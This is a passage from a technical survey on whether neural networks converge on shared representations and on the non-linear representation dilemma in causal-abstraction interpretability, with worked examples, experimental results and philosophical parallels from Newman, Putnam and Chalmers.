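They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that score depends on the number of neighbours and items but not on width. They conclude that models converge on *local neighbourhoods*, meaning which items are close to which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The evidence for global convergence became much weaker but did not disappear.

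### Neighbours, links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances once it has identified the neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either change could explain the difference in results.

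They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. If the 1,024 items were towns, their *minimum spanning tree* would be the shortest road network connecting them all, with 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the small example above, the first network's tree links $a$ to $b$ and $a$ to $c$, while the second's links $b$ to $c$ and $a$ to $c$, so the score is one half.

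After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance on both measures, and more capable models generally agreed more. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that the pattern of relations converges globally as well as locally.

However, much of the tree reflects local structure. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and with 1,024 items these make up at least half of the 1,023 links. These local links may explain much of the correlation. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

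They then tested distances by giving each shared link less credit if its length differs between the models. After rescaling each model's distances to a common standard, they multiply the credit by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two lengths and $\tau$, which here has nothing to do with the calibration threshold, sets how strict the test is.

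| $\tau$ | Credit if one length is 10% greater | Neighbour agreement that remains | Tree agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

These figures are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10–20% and a few matched much more closely. Any stricter test lowers the score, so the fall alone is weak evidence. It is more informative that the advantage of more capable models shrank as the test became stricter. The local and global measures also weakened at nearly the same rate, which supports the view that the important distinction is between relations and distances. They differed clearly only at the strictest setting, $\tau = 0.0001$, where 89.7% of the pairs still agreed more than chance on neighbours but only 40.2% did on the tree.

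### How fine is the agreement?

All these tests used the same 1,024 items, so even a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only a handful of cars, both models will place them near each other because nothing else is closer. With a million items, a car's nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model can be captions about the same make of car.

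*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With ten neighbours, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the drop. When the nearest 1% of all items counted as neighbours instead, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. This suggests that the "local" agreement that survived calibration is mostly agreement about broad categories.

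Missing information in captions explains part of the gap. If a caption doesn't mention a car's pose, the pose isn't redundant over picture and caption, so even the theory of natural latents gives no reason to expect a language model to share it. But when Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer captions for ImageNet pictures, agreement improved up to about 100–250 words and then levelled off. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

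They also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer ones didn't continue the upward trend. On two older benchmarks, the trend partly continued. They kept the vision models fixed, so the result doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

### A proof for deep linear networks

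In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that agreement is perfect in one simplified setting, where the networks have many linear layers and no nonlinear units. Fixed invertible matrices before and after the trainable layers stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. Each receives its own invertible transformation of the same inputs, much as a picture and a caption might present the same scene. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise.

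Almost all global minima lack a shared representation, because one can insert any $T$ and $T^{-1}$ between two layers, as in the example at the start. Ziyin and Chuang argue that SGD nevertheless prefers the minima that have one. Their key assumption is that SGD with a small learning rate $\eta$ in effect minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. At a global minimum the *average* gradient is zero, but label noise means that individual examples still push the weights in various directions. The second term penalises minima where these pushes are large.

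A small case shows how this leads to agreement. Suppose the task is to reproduce two uncorrelated inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, from labels with equal, independent noise. The network has one hidden layer with activations $(p\,x_1, q\,x_2)$, so its output weights must be $1/p$ and $1/q$. Every nonzero $p$ and $q$ gives a global minimum of the ordinary loss. The penalty is proportional to

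$$2(p^2 + q^2) + A\left(\frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{q^2}\right),$$

where $A$ is the average squared length of the input that the network receives. The first part comes from the gradients of the output weights, and the second from those of the first layer. The penalty is lowest when $p^2 = q^2 = \sqrt{A/2}$.

If one network receives $(x_1, x_2)$, then $A = 2$ and $p = q = 1$. If another receives $(x_1, 10x_2)$, then $A = 101$ and $p = q \approx 2.7$. The second network's first layer undoes the stretching of $x_2$, and the two hidden representations differ only in overall scale. The general theorem extends this to every layer of both networks, up to scale and rotation, if the networks are wide enough to represent the target.

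None of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed is at work here, since all the solutions compute the same function. The agreement comes from how training chooses among them, just as the convergence to non-robust networks did. Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break it:

| Change | Why agreement fails |
|---|---|
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | The smallest weights keep part of the stretching: without the gradient penalty, the second network above has $p = 1$ and $q \approx 3.2$ |
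| Gradient flow | Infinitely small steps remove the gradient penalty, so the result depends on the starting weights |
| Different transformations of the labels | The hidden layers depend on what the network has to output |
| Training that ends at a saddle point or local minimum | The network has not learned the whole target |
| Features that only one network's data contain | The networks have different information to represent |
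| The edge of stability | The shared solution can be too sharp for SGD to settle there |

Weight decay is common in deep learning, and it alone makes perfect agreement unlikely in practice. The proof also needs label noise that is independent of the input. Without noise, the gradient on every example is zero at every global minimum, so the penalty is the same at all of them.

Ziyin and Chuang characterise the minimisers of the modified loss but do not prove that SGD converges to them. They report that experiments on deep linear networks show the perfect agreement. *Learning the identity* (2026) applies the same idea to a two-layer linear network that learns to copy its inputs from examples with noisy labels. The solutions it predicts closely match those SGD finds, but it does not prove convergence either.

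### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of networks with identical outputs but different internal representations. The example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was produced by a small network that computed a pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the parents' networks to produce the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

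Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generates the skull image into an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using SGD, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

Because the only input is a position, one can also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patches, and the two sides don't match until the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can alter the height of the mouth or close one of the skull's eyes. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture with no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call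 the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it handles the two sides separately, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect one another.

Kumar and colleagues still found the disorder in the trained network when they looked at the main directions of variation instead of individual units, and when they moved the weights in random directions. These checks matter because the network might have tidy features that don't line up with individual units, since a rotation of the activations can hide them. The disorder also appeared in networks with only ReLUs.

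However, the experiment is tiny, because the paper analyses only three pictures in depth and each network learns just one. People also chose the evolved pictures over many generations, often before anyone was aiming for a skull, so the networks being compared have very different histories. The experiment refutes the claim that the same behaviour always implies the same representation, but it is weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns models trained for many tasks. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on trillions of skulls would learn that skulls are symmetric.

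Kumar and colleagues' extension to language models is more speculative. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it didn't use one general method for counting. GPT-4 doesn't have this problem, which they say could be due to either better coverage or a more unified representation.

Two later papers show that the result depends on how the network is trained. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, gave most of its weights new random values and retrained it. Some hidden units became symmetric. They got a similar effect by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. This pruning worked best at a particular depth for each picture, and other pruning methods that left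 the same number of weights didn't produce the effect. The architecture could express the evolved solution, but training never recovered it.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original researchers, changed the loss instead. A second network tries to compress the main network's activations through a narrow bottleneck, and the main network is penalized for whatever the second can't reconstruct. A network trained with this penalty to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed much more regular hidden units. With the penalty, a transformer learning division modulo 97 also reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone, not counting the training of the second network. So gradient descent doesn't have to produce fractured representations, though nobody has yet shown the same benefit in a large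 language model.

### Sharing concepts with people

Some of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing models with humans. Huh and colleagues show that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human perception does, and they cite studies that find similarities between networks and brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from their hypothesis, which predicts that larger, more capable and multimodal models should match brains better.

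Such similarities make it plausible that models and people share many broad categories. They don't establish that any sufficiently capable mind would have those categories, because the models learn from text and pictures that people made, on tasks that people chose. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations. The linear theorem is another reason for caution, since its shared representation changes when the required outputs change.

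*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement doesn't settle what a representation is about, and that some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations. Even agreement that isn't spurious may be too coarse for many purposes. Suppose an alignment plan relies on a model having the human concept of harm. The model could group ordinary descriptions of injuries and thefts as people do, and so score well on a nearest-neighbour comparison, yet differ from people about deception that leaves everyone happier. An average over ordinary examples gives little weight to such cases, though they could matter most to the plan.

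## Theorems that an explanation of a network always exists

If a map from activations to an algorithm's variables exists for every network and every algorithm, interpretability researchers learn very little about a network by finding one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a theorem of this kind about *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if changes to the network's internal activity have the same effects as changes to the algorithm's variables.

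### Swapping activity between inputs

The standard test is the *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal activity with the activity from another input, the source. If that part encodes a variable in the algorithm, the network's answer should match the algorithm's answer on the base input with that variable set to its source value. *Intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the two answers match.

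Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes AND. It has two linear hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ encodes the first input and $h_2$ the second. With the base 01 and the source 11, the algorithm takes its first variable from the source and computes 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, $h_1$ is 0.60 for the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 for the base. They add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". The other 15 combinations of base and source agree, which gives an accuracy of 94%, but the guess is still wrong.

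The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activity back, swap the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true". All 16 combinations now agree. The rotation is an example of an *alignment map*, a reversible function $\phi$ that recodes the activity before the swap. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human aims.) If $\phi_1$ is the part of the recoded activity that we swap and $\phi_2$ is the rest, the new activity is

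$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_1(h_{\text{source}}),\ \phi_2(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for rotations that make the network agree with the algorithm. They trained a small network on *hierarchical equality*, where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They found a rotation that reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

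### A map for every algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if it can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
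- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to give every variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The AND network illustrates the idea behind the proof. Another algorithm for AND first checks whether the two inputs differ, then returns "true" if they match and the first input is 1. Nothing suggests that the network works this way. But if we number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 0 to 3, we can choose an alignment map that writes each input's number into both coordinates, so that 01 becomes (1, 1) and 11 becomes (3, 3). The first coordinate can then stand for "the inputs differ", because the number determines whether they do.

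If we swap nothing, $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$ and the network gives its usual output, which is why it must already solve the task. With the base 11 and the source 01, the swap produces (1, 3). No single input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations $\phi^{-1}$ maps it to. The two inputs in the source differ, so the algorithm would output "false", and we choose activations for which the network also outputs "false". Doing the same for the other 11 mixed pairs gives an intervention accuracy of 100%.

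The general proof repeats this layer by layer. It works because a countable set of inputs uses only a negligible part of the activation space, leaving plenty of unused activations for the mixed cases. The alignment map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into those answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

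Some networks don't meet the conditions. In the hand-built parity network, 01 and 10 produce the same hidden activity, so no map can recover the first bit from it. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps different inputs distinct in every layer, if we ignore rounding.

### Perfect scores in random networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with many layers, and tested them on new examples.

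One task was indirect object identification. The model reads a text that mentions two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so it should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The researchers tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and found maps with 100% intervention accuracy at every size when the weights were *random*. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because models with random weights can't do the task. The maps can still reach this accuracy because every test involves a swap, so the map can determine the answer.

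On hierarchical equality, the most complex maps scored over 80% in random networks. In trained networks, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network stores the two comparisons. With complex maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared.

One of the algorithms for hierarchical equality copies the first object and does the rest in one step. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, but the trained maps scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A map trained on 1,000 examples fitted over 99% of them, but one trained on 1.28 million fitted no more than 55% of them. So the gap between existence and learnability also applies to the maps researchers train.

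A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". The researchers trained networks to use the first form and store its intermediate results in the second layer. In that layer, rotations scored almost 100% for the first form and about 75% for the second. Complex maps scored almost equally well for both, so their scores didn't show which form the networks used.

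Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, they can find any algorithm. There is no agreed principle for choosing a point in between.

Two of their findings suggest that the situation is less hopeless. First, the maps worked on new sentences that used the same names as the training sentences, so they had not just memorised a table. Second, when the test sentences used new names, the map for a random 410-million-parameter model failed, while the map for the trained model still scored 100%. Apparently the map for the random model relied on particular names, while the map for the trained model had learned something more general.

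Second, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The same model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A rotation came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Training therefore changes something that intervention accuracy with a complex map can't measure.

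### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in two ways.

One search looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. It found 85 perfect circuits, and the units of each could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. The other search started with two possible algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Both searches used the network's own units, without any elaborate recoding.

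The problem got worse in larger networks. As hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

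Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This makes the totals somewhat misleading, because a network can contain two working copies of the same mechanism, in which case both explanations are true. The conflict between the two algorithms for XOR is more serious, because the network would compute different intermediate results under each one.

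### What researchers find in untrained networks

Researchers had already faced a version of the dilemma with *probes*, small models trained to read a property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task instead of revealing what the network has encoded. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the probe can get right only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as more complex probes but were much more selective.

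*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar warnings about other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. In the paper's own example, a probe can use the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews are positive.

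It also cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The study used sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating features that a layer may hold in superposition. A random network usually gives different words different activations, and similar texts share many words, so its activations keep some of the structure of language. The features may be real, but they don't show that the network has learned anything.

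Random networks can even contain working mechanisms. In 2020 Eran Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough network with random weights almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network. The only training required is choosing which connections to remove. Suppose the small network has a weight of 0.3, and the large one has 1,000 random numbers in its place, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of the target, so the probability that none is that close is about 0.00004. One can then keep a number that is close enough and delete the rest.

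The choice of what to delete contains the information that training would normally have put into the weights. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is therefore no evidence that the whole network performs the task, or that it uses that subnetwork if it does. This is a reason to compare a circuit's outputs with the full model's, including its mistakes, and not only with the right answers.

### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

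Philosophers made similar arguments long before neural networks. Bertrand Russell held in 1927 that we know only the *structure* of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what the parts or relations are in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Suppose we know only that some relation arranges ten objects in a line. Some relation does this for any ten objects, so we have learned only that there are ten of them. To say more, we have to specify which relations count. Similarly, if alignment maps are unrestricted, whether a network matches an algorithm depends on little more than whether the network has enough distinct states.

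In 1988, Hilary Putnam similarly claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is in a different physical state each second, say $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$. If we define A as "$p_1$ or $p_3$" and B as "$p_2$ or $p_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B too.

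David Chalmers replied that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rules had it been in a different state. The rock's mapping covers only the states the rock actually went through. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

Interchange interventions test counterfactuals of this kind, but the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that a network can pass all such tests trivially. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Requiring each variable to correspond to its own group of units would rule out the theorem's maps, which mix all the units in a layer, but it would also rule out the rotation found for the hierarchical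 equality task, where a search for separate groups of units had failed.

### Four restrictions and what they assume

| Remedy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Allow only linear maps | The network encodes the relevant variables linearly |
| Penalise complex maps | There is a suitable measure of complexity and a fair rate of exchange with accuracy |
| Compare with random networks | A random network lacks the mechanism but is otherwise a fair comparison |
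| Test predictions on new interventions and inputs | The new cases differ from the old ones in ways that matter |

Linear maps passed the test with the known algorithm, and there is much evidence that language models encode many variables linearly. But small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, and language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether the circle is an exception depends on the definition of linear encoding, since it lies within a two-dimensional linear subspace. A perfect score with a linear map also doesn't establish what the network represents. Geiger and colleagues found a rotation that matched a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100% accuracy. Closer inspection showed that the part of the activity picked out by the rotation held the identities of the two words, not the relation between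 them.

A penalty on complexity easily rules out the maps in the proof. In the AND example, one angle specifies the rotation, while the lookup map needs an entry for each of the 12 mixed pairs. With 1,000 inputs, it would need 999,000. It is harder to choose between, for example, a rotation with 90% accuracy and a two-layer map with 100%. Researchers who study probes proposed several ways to make this trade-off but never agreed on one. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation even in their tiny networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

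Comparing a trained network with random ones takes little work and catches the worst errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, for probes, this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes many other effects much smaller. But the paper calls it "a low bar", because an explanation can fit a trained network better than a random one and still be wrong. It suggests further comparisons, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the same model, which can help show what later training added.

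Testing on new cases gave the clearest separation in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, where the map for the random model failed on new names. But that map had passed an earlier test on new sentences with familiar names. The tester has to decide which differences between cases matter, which requires some idea of how a false explanation might succeed.

### The defence of causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are inclined to keep the unrestricted definition. In their view, any alignment map gives a researcher control over the network, since every change to the algorithm's variables has a corresponding change to the activations with the same effect. They consider this enough for a minimal notion of implementation. They compare the theorem with results such as the extraction of a world model from an agent's choices, which also guarantee that a structure exists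 without specifying how the system encodes it.

They illustrate how permissive this notion is with two circuits for hierarchical equality. The first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree, so a simple recoding turns the second circuit into the first. Under the minimal notion, the second circuit therefore implements the first, although it has no separate step for the second pair. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions need not show where each variable is represented.

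Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the theorem casts doubt on the step from implementation to a good *explanation*. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, not just to account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we can predict that the child will also manage with arrows. A lookup map fitted to shapes and faces gives no such prediction. A good explanation therefore needs variables that the system would also use for new inputs, and which maps find these variables may differ between kinds of system.

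Some evidence suggests that this can work. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then predicted whether the models would correctly answer new variants of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency. The variables helped them predict this in cases where other methods could perform poorly.

This defence makes "this network implements that algorithm" a much weaker claim. In the lookup construction, whoever builds the map must already know the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, so the map gives real control but doesn't explain how the network reached its own answers. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept rival formulations of mechanics with different basic quantities. Those formulations make identical predictions in every case, whereas two explanations of a network that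 have agreed on every test so far may predict different outputs for the next input.
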